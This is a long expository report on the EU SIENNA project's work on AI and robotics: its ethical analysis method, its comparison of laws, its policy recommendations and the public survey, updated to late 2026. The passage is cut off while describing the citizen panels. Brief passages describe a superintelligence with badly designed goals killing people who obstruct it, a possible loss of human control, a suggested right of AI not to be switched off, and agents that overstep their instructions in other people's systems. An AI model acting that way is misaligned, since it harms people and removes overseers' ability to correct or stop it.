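# The SIENNA Project on AI and Robotics: Ethical Analysis, Law, Public Opinion and Guidelines

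## What SIENNA was and how it analysed the ethics of AI and robotics

SIENNA was a research project on the ethics of new technologies. Its name is short for "Stakeholder-informed ethics for new technologies with high socio-economic and human rights impact". The European Union funded it from October 2017 to March 2021 through its research and innovation programme, Horizon 2020. Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, coordinated the project. It covered three areas of technology: AI and robotics, human enhancement (the use of technology to extend people's physical or mental abilities), and human genomics.

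EU-funded projects report to the European Commission in numbered documents called deliverables, and SIENNA's deliverables on AI build on one another. D4.1, from April 2018, reviewed the state of the art. Other tasks compared laws and surveyed existing codes of research ethics. SIENNA submitted D4.4, the ethical analysis, to the Commission in August 2019, along with reports on a public survey and citizen panels. The project planned to build an ethical framework on that analysis in D4.7 and to offer practical proposals, such as a code of conduct for researchers, in the D5 reports. In D6.1, from February 2021, Brey's team wrote up the method so that others could apply it to other technologies.

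*State-of-the-art Review* (Jansen, Broadhead and colleagues, 2018) set the definitions for the later work. It defines AI as the science and engineering of machines with capabilities that people consider intelligent by the standard of human intelligence, including reasoning, planning, solving problems, using language and learning. It defines robotics as the design, development and use of electro-mechanical machines that have sensors and actuators (parts that produce movement and force) and do their tasks with little or no outside control. The review also distinguishes "strong AI", which could carry out any mental task that a human can and might have mental states like those of a human mind, from "weak AI", which does intelligent work in one domain, such as sorting images. Weak AI had dominated research for decades. The project classed the ethical issues of intelligent robots, which belong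 to both fields, under robotics.

### How the analysis worked

In *Ethical Analysis of AI and Robotics Technologies* (D4.4), Jansen, Brey and colleagues (2019) set out to find all the major ethical issues that AI and robots raise now or could raise within twenty years. The scope of D4.4 depends heavily on what counts as an ethical issue. In *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies*, Brey, King and colleagues (2021) define one as "any situation in which moral harm might occur", that is, any situation that might set back a moral value, virtue, norm or principle. A moral dilemma also involves a choice between two moral goods in which either option is problematic. In their example, a security camera with facial recognition raises an ethical issue because it threatens privacy, even if it does no good at all. If the camera also helps to catch criminals, each protection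 for privacy may reduce security, and the issue becomes a dilemma.

This definition is easy to meet, because almost any technology might harm some value in some situation. It also gives no way to rank a remote harm against a likely one. This partly explains why the ethical analysis in D4.4 fills about 150 pages, and why its summary tables list issues without weighting them.

The method has six steps. The analysts first define the subject, aims and scope, then describe the technology and its likely development. Next they identify who has a stake in it and what effects it may have. In the fourth step they identify the ethical issues, and in the fifth they analyse and evaluate them, working out which values are involved and where they conflict. The sixth step, recommendations, is optional. For D4.4 the team drew mostly on published literature. They also held a small workshop and nine interviews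 with technical experts in late 2018, and two workshops of about twenty people each in London and Uppsala in 2019. Where there was little literature, they used ethical checklists.

Jansen and colleagues write in their summary that they carried out five of the six steps, but in their chapter on method they give the more exact count of four steps and part of the fifth. They analysed the issues but did not evaluate them, so D4.4 is meant to contain no judgements of right and wrong and no solutions; those were to follow in D4.7. In the pages on robots, however, they write that "it is critical to establish chains of responsibility for these technologies", which reads as a recommendation. Brey and colleagues later reorganised the scheme into seven steps and made evaluation a separate, optional step.

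The analysis takes its structure from anticipatory technology ethics, an approach that Brey published in 2012 for finding the ethical issues of a technology before it matures. The approach separates three levels because different issues appear at each. At the technology level, the analyst considers the aims and basic techniques of the field as a whole, and the risks common to most of what it produces. At the product level, the analyst considers types of artefact, such as drones or chatbots, across all their uses. At the application level, the analyst considers what happens when particular people use those products in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a war.

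SIENNA looked up to twenty years ahead and gave most weight to the first five to ten. The team judged that a longer horizon would make the analysis too speculative and that a shorter one would leave little to anticipate. They gave no other reason for choosing twenty years.

### One robot at three levels

SIENNA defines a humanoid robot as one that resembles a human being in looks or behaviour. A social robot, which may also be humanoid, interacts with people through social behaviour and follows the rules of a social role.

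At the technology level, the relevant aim is to mimic human (or animal) social behaviour. Jansen and colleagues see several problems with this aim. Time with machines may replace time with people, and people may lose social skills for lack of practice. Machines may do worse at tasks that depend on good social contact. People may also mistake a machine for a real person. The first worry rests on the stated assumption that, for the foreseeable future, AI will not come close to the full range of human social intelligence. Better imitation would weaken that worry but make deception more likely, so progress in the technology would not remove the ethical problem.

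At the product level, the trouble can be traced more definitely to anthropomorphism, in which people credit the robot with thoughts and feelings it does not have. According to the team, this leads to three errors.

- **Misplaced moral accountability.** People blame the robot for what its makers chose. Users call Siri, Apple's voice assistant, "sassy", though it only gives the replies that its programmers wrote. Manufacturers may escape scrutiny as a result.
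- **Misplaced trust.** People let a humanlike robot into their private lives as they would a friend, but the robot may record, store and transmit what it hears.
- **Misplaced empathy.** Fellow feeling for a robot is not bad in itself, the authors say, but a company can design for it in order to extract intimate information.

People have some natural protection, because a robot that looks almost human tends to strike them as creepy, an effect known as the uncanny valley, and the discomfort reminds them that they are dealing with a machine. Children, elderly people and people with cognitive disabilities seem to feel this discomfort less, and they are among the groups for whom developers propose companion and therapy robots. Robots that look less human may carry less of this risk. PARO, a robotic seal, can still offer company and lower stress, and according to the analysis, such machines probably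 leave less room for psychological manipulation. At this level, the ethical question is partly how human the machine should look. Members of the public rejected human-like robots when SIENNA asked them.

At the application level, Jansen and colleagues ask who is responsible when a care robot injures someone at home, whether a robot may override a patient's wishes, and whether it may trick a patient into taking necessary medicine. Deception looked like a plain harm at the technology level, but here it might serve the patient's health, so it becomes a dilemma as the project defines the term.

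Companionship is harder to assess, because the same robot may isolate people who come to prefer its easier company or help people who are already isolated. The team reports a dispute between two philosophers over robots in elderly care. Robert Sparrow holds that robots cannot give the recognition and respect that old people's well-being depends on, and that institutions will probably use them to replace the staff who can. Mark Coeckelbergh answers that such dystopian scenarios are misleading. He argues that some old people need care that does not treat them as fully autonomous, and that future generations may handle the machines far better. The two disagree partly about what care homes would do with the robots, an empirical question that D4.4 offers no data to settle.

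### Superintelligence and machines with morals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match human ability across mental tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed it. Jansen and colleagues cover both in less than a page, though they return to some of the same fears in their chapter on robots. They raise four concerns and record different doubts about each.

The first is that an AGI might be conscious and suffer, especially if humans would not or could not give it legal rights. The authors write only that such systems "may (or may not)" be conscious. They doubt that it is wise to jump to legal personhood for robots, as they say Saudi Arabia did for one robot. They still advise caution, partly because the way people treat humanlike machines may reveal something unpleasant about people.

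A second concern is that AGI could make humans obsolete in much of the economy. The authors express their strongest doubts about this concern. They say that debates about obsolescence are mostly about far-off androids and that the fear may be unwarranted at present. They think many worries about robots and jobs are out of proportion to the actual speed of automation, and they cite studies that expect workers to move into maintaining the machines and into tasks that robots cannot yet do. They worry more that automation will widen existing class divisions.

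The other two concerns are about control. One is that a superintelligence might have badly designed goals. The standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and is willing to kill anyone who gets in the way. The other is that an AGI might improve itself in repeated cycles, causing an "intelligence explosion" with consequences nobody could predict. The authors' only objection to these two concerns is that AGI is a long way off. They add that the motives of robots that evolve would probably be opaque, and that humans would find it hard to regain control of such robots once they had lost it.

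Much therefore depends on when AGI might arrive. The team cites its own interviews with five AI experts in January 2019 and a larger survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The team concludes that AGI is unlikely within twenty years. But an even chance by the 2040s leaves room for a substantial chance before 2039, the end of SIENNA's window. Given how large a harm the team describes, its forecast seems a poor reason to give the subject only a page. The team also does not explain why a capable system would end up with a bad goal, or why self-improvement would keep accelerating instead of slowing down, which are the steps that sceptics dispute.

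Machine ethics, which means building moral decision-making into machines, gets far more space, about five pages. Jansen and colleagues say people attempt it because a computer model of morality might teach us about human morality, and because machines that act on their own among people will face moral dilemmas. Designers can work from the top down, by programming in an ethical theory, or from the bottom up, by having the machine learn from cases. Some combine the two or imitate human moral psychology, and other proposals aim to constrain AGI.

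The top-down route needs an ethical theory, and philosophers do not agree on one. The team notes familiar objections to both main kinds. Theories based on consequences can demand too much of people and override individual rights, while theories based on duties can permit catastrophe and handle conflicts between duties badly. Philosophers also disagree about whether every conflict between values can be resolved. Monists hold that all values reduce to one, so every conflict has a solution in principle. Pluralists hold instead that there are several basic values that no common measure can rank. If they are right, some dilemmas have no single best answer for a machine to compute, and the machine may freeze or act unpredictably. A designer can add a rule of thumb to break ties, but if millions of machines share it, one group's values spread to everyone. Stephen Cave and colleagues call this "value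 imperialism" in a 2019 paper that the team follows closely here.

A system that learns ethics from cases does not need a written theory, but it can learn bad principles from bad examples. Both this kind of system and one that follows a written theory can go wrong because they have false information, or because no computer can trace the consequences of an act through many people over a long time. Hackers and malicious trainers could also make either system cause harm. An error rate that society tolerates in one person may be intolerable in a system with many copies, and this applies well beyond ethics.

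The team's argument about moral status is weaker. They think conscious machines are unlikely within twenty years, but suggest that a machine able to reflect on itself might look like an agent with intentions, and that people might then treat it as a moral agent. Since all moral agents are also moral patients (beings whose interests count), they argue, the machine would have claims of its own. Humans might owe it the right not to be switched off, a vote, perhaps even a homeland. But the fact that people treat a machine as a moral agent does not show that it is one, or that it has interests anyone could harm.

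Access is a further worry, since only armies and large companies may be able to afford such systems. The last concern is what Cave and colleagues call the automation paradox. A machine that does a job well hides human incompetence and erodes human skill, then fails in the rare, hard cases where someone must take over. A doctor who has left difficult moral choices to a machine would then face only the hardest ones, out of practice and short of time. This objection assumes only that moral judgement is a skill that fades without use, so it does not depend on consciousness or on any particular theory of ethics. To support that assumption, Cave and colleagues point to the effort that schools and professions put into teaching moral judgement.

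### The debate in twelve countries

Alongside the philosophical work, SIENNA's partners studied how academics and popular media in twelve countries were discussing AI and robots. Eight of the countries were then in the EU (France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom), and the other four were Brazil, China, South Africa and the United States. In each country, researchers searched Google Scholar for academic work and Google for popular media, going back to 2000. They kept only pieces that dealt with the country's own circumstances and whose authors were at institutions there, and analysed at most twenty academic and twenty popular pieces per country.

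Jansen and colleagues found broad academic debate in China, Germany and the United States, a more modest one in France, and little in Brazil, Greece, Poland, South Africa, Spain, Sweden and the UK. They do not place the Netherlands in any of these groups. The most common topics were defence, medicine, transport and the workplace, and they found the attention to defence, above all to autonomous weapons, especially notable. In the United States, drones and autonomous weapons were the leading academic topic by a wide margin. The media covered much the same topics, with slightly more about the economy.

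These results are limited, as the researchers acknowledge. They had hoped to find issues missing from the international literature but found few, and they lacked the time for a proper comparison. They did not study the French media, and their Swedish media study covers only six articles. The selection rule also affected the results, because British academics write for an international readership and a search for work about Britain therefore finds little. So "scant" here reflects how much of a country's debate is about that country more than how active the debate is.

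### Can anyone do ethics in advance?

The main objection to anticipatory ethics, which Brey and colleagues raise themselves, is that it relies on speculation about the future, and knowledge of the future is quite uncertain. They reply that two of the four rival approaches they list, ethical risk analysis and most methods of stakeholder deliberation, have the same problem. Assessing the risks of a new technology requires assumptions about the future, and deliberating about it usually does too. The objection largely does not apply to the other two approaches, which Brey and colleagues criticise for other reasons. They consider generic approaches too narrow because these look only for issues that do not depend on particular products or uses. They argue that experimental approaches, which treat the introduction of a technology as a social experiment, cover how to run the experiment responsibly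 but do not address the ethical issues themselves.

This defence is only comparative, because a weakness remains even if other methods share it. Brey's team gives a better argument for starting early, which is that the longer ethicists wait, the more choices developers will have made without them and the harder it becomes to change course. That is a good reason to try, but it does not show that the attempt succeeds, and SIENNA could not show this either. When Brey's team calls the method carefully tested, they mean that they applied it to three fields of technology and revised it as they went. In 2021 it was too early to check many forecasts against events.

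A partial check is possible by late 2026, seven years after D4.4, because the team gave most weight to the five-to-ten-year range.

Jansen and colleagues wrote about language systems for translation, text analysis, speech recognition and text generation. They warned that software could identify anonymous authors from their style, that always-on speakers could record people by mistake, and that captioning worked less well for women's voices. They described a translation system that turned a gender-neutral Turkish sentence into "he is a doctor" but "she is a nurse". They also noted that neural networks improved accuracy but made systems less transparent. All of these concerns remain relevant. In their pages on language, they did not predict a single general-purpose model that converses, writes software and works through mathematics.

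Their account of intelligent agents, programs that pursue goals on their own, has lasted better. They sorted agents along seven dimensions, including how visible an agent is, how much control it has over the user's actions, how sociable it is and how much it learns. These led them to worry about agents that nudge people in how they vote or choose a partner, recommenders that try to addict their users, and learned behaviour for which nobody can fairly be blamed. But their examples were phone assistants, customer service chatbots and video game characters. An agent in late 2026 can often finish a programming job that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it may work in a team with other agents. Developers now have to deal with agents that overstep their instructions inside other people's systems. The seven dimensions cover this only indirectly, because the team saw authority mainly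 as power over the user.

The product categories are now the most outdated part of the analysis. D4.4 treats language systems, intelligent agents, knowledge-based systems and emotion-reading systems as separate types, each with its own list of issues, but one model can now be all four. The view that AGI was unlikely before 2039 also looks much less reliable, as several forecasters now expect AI to match the best human experts by about 2030. The values on the lists (privacy, fairness, transparency, responsibility) still apply, but a generic approach would have supplied them without any forecast. Judging from this evidence, which covers two of the seventeen product types, the anticipatory part of the method was least useful for the technologies that have changed most.

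## The laws SIENNA compared and the legal changes it recommended

SIENNA's lawyers looked less far ahead than its philosophers and mainly studied how well existing law covered AI and robots. Trilateral Research, a British consultancy, and the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organisation, led the work. The resulting report, D4.2, *Analysis of the legal and human rights requirements for AI and robotics*, covers international, EU and regional law, and compares the laws of the twelve countries whose public debates the project also studied.

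Partner institutions wrote the country reports in 2018 and 2019, and the core team combined them. The UK report came first, to test the guidelines and questions. Rodrigues (2019), in *Law, AI and robotics*, asked whether AI and robotics had led the country to amend constitutional or human rights law, whether it planned new legislation or regulators, and whether its highest courts had decided relevant cases. The questions also covered four narrower issues: discrimination by algorithms, intellectual property in works that AI creates, a legal status for robots, and liability for the damage robots cause. The team chose these because they were prominent in policy and academic debate and could affect human rights. The four did not include surveillance or autonomous weapons, which feature heavily in the later recommendations.

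*Recommendations for the enhancement of the existing legal frameworks* (Siemaszko, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the twelve countries had made major changes to human rights or constitutional legislation in direct response to AI. In the American report, *Ethics and Governance of AI and Robotics*, Bavitz, Holland and Nishi (2018) found no coherent federal policy, national regulator or binding federal precedent, but they did find hundreds of state and federal laws on self-driving vehicles and drones. They could not search exhaustively, partly because lawmakers use many different terms, such as "personal delivery device". The Brazilian report, which SIENNA (2019) published separately, also covers binding resolutions from the medical council, the traffic council and the bar, which a comparison of statutes alone would have missed.

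### The United Kingdom as an example

In December 2018 the UK had no general law on AI, and its government agreed with a House of Lords committee that a blanket law would be inappropriate. Much of Rodrigues's report examines how far ordinary law already applied to AI.

The Equality Act 2010 does not mention algorithms, but it forbids anyone who serves the public to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or disability. One lawyer whom Rodrigues cites thinks this covers free services such as search engines. People who are discriminated against still have to find out what happened. Data protection law helps a little, because people can ask to see the personal data an organisation processes about them, and may learn from it that a system relied on discriminatory data.

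Parliament had already settled who pays when a self-driving car causes an accident. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if the car was insured and driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable. The victim does not have to work out whether the sensors, the software or the owner was at fault. The insurer can limit what it owes the policyholder if someone altered the software against the terms of the policy or failed to install a safety-critical update.

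Most other robots fall under consumer law and the law of negligence, where a claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of it, and damage that the breach caused. Rodrigues notes that commentators often call this area "legally grey". Rodrigues considers one case clear-cut, that of a patient who died after robot-assisted heart surgery in Newcastle in 2015. The lead surgeon lacked training on the robot. But the ruling came from an inquest, which establishes how someone died, not who is liable. The case is also fairly easy because the apparent fault was human. Deciding who should pay is much harder when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did harm.

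Intellectual property raises a similar problem. In UK copyright law, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. If a system works so independently that nobody made those arrangements, the work may have no author and no copyright.

Rodrigues concludes that UK law is flexible enough to adapt and warns against hasty regulation. The report also criticises the British debate for focusing on privacy and data protection while neglecting other rights, such as life, liberty and freedom of thought.

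### Three kinds of legal gap

A country without an AI law may still have plenty of law that applies to AI. *Report on adapting methods for legal analysis of emerging technologies* (D6.2; Siemaszko, Kalisz and colleagues, 2021), which reviews SIENNA's own legal method, makes this point and advises analysts to ask, case by case, whether existing rules still serve their purpose. SIENNA found at least three ways in which rules may fail to do so.

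Existing law does not cover some kinds of algorithmic discrimination. EU directives against discrimination protect a fixed list of characteristics: sex, racial or ethnic origin, age, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation. If an algorithm treats people worse because they are poor, the directives protect them only if poverty is linked to one of those characteristics. Only new legislation would close this gap, and the 2020 recommendations suggest adding grounds such as financial status.

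In other cases a rule exists, but it is unclear what it covers. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 makes producers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product, and a clearer definition of "product" might be enough to settle this.

A clear rule can also fail in practice. EU law already prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage. An algorithm can discriminate this way without the company or the victim noticing, so the victim does not sue. In 2018 the British government let businesses decide whether to disclose their use of AI to customers. Rodrigues points out that people cannot exercise their rights against an automated decision they do not know about. Another prohibition would add little in such cases, and records,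 audits and accessible complaints procedures would probably do more.

D6.2 also describes the opposite problem of laws so broad, or so heavily enforced, that they restrict things they should not. SIENNA gave this less attention, and nearly all its recommendations on AI add or extend rules.

The review found that the original method was flexible enough for three very different fields but left analysts to make many substantive choices themselves. The revised version has four steps: set the scope, identify the issues, analyse the relevant law, and look for gaps. The first step uses Brey's three levels of technology, product and application. The second includes a warning that analysts can reproduce existing inequalities if they overlook risks to disadvantaged groups. Project members, including Rodrigues for AI, carried out the review, so it is not an independent test.

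### What SIENNA wanted to change

In July 2020 Siemaszko and colleagues turned the findings into recommendations, in D5.6. For each action they name a responsible body, the likely obstacles and a priority. Priority 1 means action within twelve months, 2 within two years, 3 within three to five years, and 4 within five to ten. The priorities are the researchers' own judgements, based on D4.2, a limited review of the literature and some consultation. These are some of the main ones:

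| Level | Recommended action | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| International | Explain how existing human rights treaties apply to AI and robots | 1 |
| International | Ban lethal autonomous weapons | 1 |
| International | Adopt a new human rights treaty on AI and robotics | 4 |
| EU | Create a specific legal framework for AI and robotics | 1 |
| EU | Prohibit large-scale scoring of individuals and, by default, racial profiling | 1 |
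| EU | Define "high-risk" AI and clarify what a "product" is in liability law | 2 |
| EU | Create or designate a European agency for AI | 2 |
| EU | Set up a fund for robot damage that insurance does not cover | 3 |
| National | Prohibit automated facial recognition in public places | 1 |
| National | Revise liability law or write new law | 3 |
| National | Set up a register of algorithms that government uses | 3 |

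SIENNA's main message on international law was that AI does not require a new human rights framework. A new treaty would take years, lacks global consensus and might further complicate an already complex body of law. SIENNA preferred that the UN committees overseeing existing treaties explain how those treaties apply to AI. Some of the people it consulted doubted that human rights instruments needed changing at all and saw more benefit in reforming product liability and data protection law.

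They also list a lack of global consensus as an obstacle to banning autonomous weapons, yet they give the ban priority 1. They explain that states may agree more easily on one specific issue, which is plausible but does not make a twelve-month deadline realistic. The priorities seem to reflect how urgent they thought a problem was more than how soon anyone could solve it.

Siemaszko and colleagues wanted common standards across EU member states, but also rules that could vary by sector and use. These aims are in tension, and one participant in their webinar thought that differences between sectors made a general framework difficult. Siemaszko and colleagues also took seriously the worry that EU rules might slow progress and make Europe less competitive, and said it needed further thought. Members of the public on SIENNA's panels raised the same worry, though support for regulation was widespread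 among them.

SIENNA's *Enhancing EU legal frameworks for AI & robotics*, a policy brief Trilateral prepared for the EU institutions in December 2020, repeats the call to prohibit large-scale scoring and, by default, AI-based racial profiling. "By default" leaves room for exceptions, and the brief recommends strict controls where profiling is used. D5.6 had recommended a ban without that qualification to the UN General Assembly and the Council of Europe. Neither document defines large-scale scoring, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover ordinary credit scores.

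SIENNA's February 2021 brief for national governments, *Responsible AI and robotics*, repeats the call to prohibit facial recognition in public places. It also adds women to the groups that should have special legal protection, alongside children, racial and religious minorities, political opposition and activists.

### Should a robot have legal status?

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so the law does not require a body or a mind. SIENNA nevertheless advised the EU not to create a legal status for autonomous systems for the time being. The argument in D5.6 draws mainly on a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, and runs roughly like this:

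1. Legal personhood might protect the moral interests of AI systems, but it is very doubtful that they have any.
2. People whom an "electronic person" harmed might struggle to hold it to account, especially if it had rights without matching obligations.
3. Unscrupulous people could use it as a shield against liability for their own conduct, and courts might be unable to reach them.
4. These costs outweigh the doubtful benefit.
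5. Legal personhood is also a matter for the member states, and it is politically divisive.

The argument for giving robots legal personality does not depend on their having feelings. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider electronic personality for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be held responsible for compensating people for the damage they cause. When the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner and the robot's own learning have all contributed to an accident, a victim may be unable to prove who was at fault. If the robot had legal status and insurance, the victim could sue the robot itself.

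Something like personhood might also arise without new legislation. Rodrigues describes a proposal by Shawn Bayern and colleagues in which two companies form a British limited liability partnership and agree to treat an autonomous system's acts as the partnership's own. Nobody was known to have tested this. If it works, such systems could act in law through a company even if legislators decline to create a new status for them. The proposal also weakens the third premise a little, because people can already hide behind companies, and the law tries to control that abuse without abolishing companies.

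In a study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2020) proposes a simpler way to give the victim a defendant, which is to make whichever party can best control and manage the risk strictly liable. Victims would know whom to sue and would not have to prove fault, and the party who paid would be the one best able to prevent the next accident. This removes most of the practical case for electronic persons, so SIENNA's conclusion looks right, though strict liability supports it better than the premises about abuse do. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, whom Siemaszko and colleagues also cite, takes a middle position. He would set full personhood aside in the medium term but experiment with new forms of accountability for robots in contract and business law.

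Evidence that AI systems can suffer could weaken the first premise. Even then, the law could protect AI systems without making them legal persons, as animal welfare laws do for animals.

### The recommendations and the law in late 2026

The EU has since adopted the framework that SIENNA wanted, the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, nine months after D5.6. It is doubtful how much SIENNA influenced it. The team answered a Commission consultation in June 2020 and, with a related project called SHERPA, commented on a draft report in the European Parliament. But the Commission had already published its own plans in February 2020, and Siemaszko and colleagues acknowledge that the EU was already considering their urgent priorities to some extent.

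The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions took effect in February 2025. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) says most of its provisions are scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those inside products covered by other EU safety laws.

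As an EU regulation, the act applies directly in every member state, as Legal 500 notes, which meets the call for consistency. It defines high-risk uses and requires conformity assessments and record-keeping, as SIENNA had recommended. It places duties on the people and companies that supply and use AI, and gives the systems no legal status. The Commission set up an AI Office within its own administration instead of a separate agency. Some sector-specific law remains alongside the act. For robots, the new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive in which SIENNA had seen gaps. According to *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024), the new regulation covers robot autonomy and self-evolving behaviour.

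The act's prohibitions are narrower than those SIENNA asked for. It bans scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics if they lead to disproportionate treatment or to harm in an unrelated context, but it allows credit scoring, which it treats as high-risk. It has no general ban on racial profiling, but it prohibits certain systems that infer race from biometric data, and systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. A system that used postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity might fall outside both rules. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding victims of trafficking or stopping a terrorist attack, and may search recorded footage under certain conditions, although SIENNA had asked national parliaments for a plain prohibition.

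The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product and makes defects easier to prove in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 could have helped with discrimination claims by making it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring algorithm must still rely mostly on national law and existing rules against discrimination.

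The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, sooner than SIENNA had thought necessary. Four years earlier, D5.6 had put such a treaty five to ten years away. The convention is close to what Siemaszko and colleagues wanted, because it requires states to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI and does not create new rights. It excludes national defence, so it does not cover autonomous weapons. It also lets each state choose how to address the risks from private companies, unless the companies are acting for public authorities.

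## What citizens said in the survey and the panels

SIENNA hired the polling company Kantar to find out what the public knew about AI and robots and which uses they would accept. Kantar surveyed people by telephone in eleven countries in March and April 2019, and that April it also held a day-long citizen panel in each of five European cities. The survey and panels also covered human genomics and human enhancement, which left little time for AI and robots.

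### The survey

Kantar interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of eleven countries, seven in the EU (France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden) and four outside it (Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United States). SIENNA had wanted to survey China, where it had a partner, but chose South Korea instead because a new Chinese law prohibited social surveys without the government's consent (Hamlyn, Brey and colleagues, 2019, *Public views on artificial intelligence and robots*, D4.5).

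Interviewers described robots as machines that do tasks by themselves, such as surgery or cleaning the house. They described AI as computer programs that do tasks people normally do, and gave Siri, self-driving cars and face recognition as examples. In most questions, they called the two together "intelligent machines". Each country counts equally in the averages below, so Greece has as much weight as the United States.

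| Question (shortened) | All-country average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it okay if robots in workplaces and public places look and behave like humans? | 29% agree, 52% disagree | South Korea, 52% agree | France, 17% |
| Is it acceptable to have a robot as a romantic partner? | 12% agree, 72% disagree | Netherlands, 30% agree | Greece and Poland, 5% |
| Will machines understand and communicate as well as humans within 20 years? | 63% likely, 36% unlikely | South Korea, 78% likely | Sweden, 49% |
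| Will machines be able to replace scientists, teachers, doctors or lawyers within 20 years? | 45% likely, 53% unlikely | South Korea, 72% likely | Germany, 31% |
| If machines could do most human jobs, would there be more inequality between rich and poor? | 61% more, 11% less, 23% no difference | Spain, 71% more | South Africa, 50% |
| If machines were everywhere, would people have more or less control over their decisions and actions? | 55% less, 13% more, 28% the same | Germany, 66% less | South Korea, 39% |
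| How positive do you feel about the machines' impact on your country, from 0 to 10? | 46% positive (6–10), 30% negative (0–4), 23% neutral (5) | Netherlands, 61% positive | France, 31% |

In the detailed results of D4.5, 45% of respondents expected machines to replace professionals (10% "definitely" and 35% "probably") and 53% did not. The executive summary reverses these figures, giving 53% as the share who expected it. The summary must be wrong, because Hamlyn and colleagues give figures for ten of the eleven countries, and the average could reach 53% only if the figure for the eleventh, France, were 131%.

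South Koreans were the most enthusiastic on most questions. South Korea was the only country where more people accepted human-like robots than rejected them, and 29% of South Koreans expected machines to give people more control, over twice the average. The Dutch were even more positive about the overall impact (61%, against 55% in South Korea) but expected much less of the technology. Only 32% thought machines would be able to replace professionals.

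The French were the least positive, at 31%, according to *People prefer robots that look different from them*, a University of Twente press release about the survey. Some 69% of them rejected human-like robots, but 64% expected machines to communicate as well as humans, close to the average.

South Africans were divided, with the largest shares of both strongly positive scores (31% chose 8 to 10) and strongly negative ones (26% chose 0 to 2). Only half expected more inequality, and 21% expected less. Hamlyn and colleagues think the country's extreme inequality probably explains the split, but they did not test this. Almost a quarter of South Africans had never heard of robots, and almost as many had never heard of AI, so some were judging technologies they had only just learned about.

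Men were more positive overall than women (55% to 37%), and people aged 18 to 34 were more positive than those aged 55 and over (54% to 39%). People who said they knew at least a fair amount about AI were more positive than those who knew little or nothing (54% to 34%). In Brazil, however, men and women were equally positive, and older people were more positive than younger people. Men were more accepting of human-like robots than women in all eleven countries (36% to 22% on average). But expectations about what machines would be able to do and whether inequality would increase differed little by gender or age.

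The survey cannot show whether learning about AI makes people like it. People who already like technology probably read more about it, and men also claimed more knowledge than women did.

Only 2% to 8% of the eligible telephone numbers, depending on the country, produced a completed interview. The people who answered were unusually well educated. In South Korea, 76% of the sample had a degree, compared with 36% of the population. Kantar weighted the results by age, gender, education and work status, but could not weight them by interest in the subject. If people who follow technology were more willing to take part, the survey probably overstates how positive the public was.

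The interviews were also very short. The median time for the ten questions on AI and robots was 4.2 minutes, or about 25 seconds per question, including the time to read it out. Kantar had tested draft questions on ten people each in the Netherlands, Poland and South Africa, and simplified those it found too complex. Interviewers accepted "don't know" as an answer but did not offer it.

In a foreword added in 2020, Brey warns that such results "are not meant to answer policy questions", though they can help to refine them. His warning applies to the question on romantic partners. Interviewers asked whether such a relationship was "acceptable", but the executive summary rephrases this as whether people "should be allowed" to have one. Someone can disapprove of a relationship without wanting it banned, and the interviewers didn't ask about a ban. Brey also goes slightly beyond the survey's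 findings when he says in the University of Twente release that most people accept robots and AI. The survey had no question on general acceptance, and fewer than half of respondents were positive about the impact.

### Worried and positive at the same time

Most respondents expected more inequality and less control, although more of them were positive than negative about intelligent machines overall. These expectations were more common among people with a negative overall view, of whom 69% expected more inequality and 74% expected less control. But 52% of the positive group also expected more inequality, and 42% expected less control. Roughly a quarter of all respondents were therefore positive about intelligent machines and also thought the machines would widen the gap between rich and poor.

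The question about overall impact came last, straight after the one about control, so these people had not simply overlooked the risks. Perhaps they thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. The survey cannot confirm this, since it had no question about benefits such as better medicine or less tedious work. The panels offer some support, because participants welcomed robots for dangerous and boring tasks while worrying about who would lose their jobs.

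The wording probably matters too. The inequality question asked people to suppose that machines could do most human jobs, and the control question asked them to imagine machines everywhere, from homes and schools to banks. The overall question included neither scenario, so a person could fear those extremes and still welcome the changes they expected.

Another problem is that the scale ran from "not at all positive" to "completely positive", with no negative end. Hamlyn and colleagues counted scores of 0 to 4 as negative, but someone who answered 4 may have felt mildly positive. The lead of 46% to 30% therefore depends partly on that cutoff.

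### What the panels found acceptable

The panels met in Paris, Hamburg, Warsaw, Athens and Madrid, with 253 people in all. Participants spent a Saturday in groups of about ten, spending two hours on each of SIENNA's three technologies. Kantar paid them for their time. At least ten people in each city came from groups that the technologies might disadvantage, such as disabled people, people over 70 and some immigrants.

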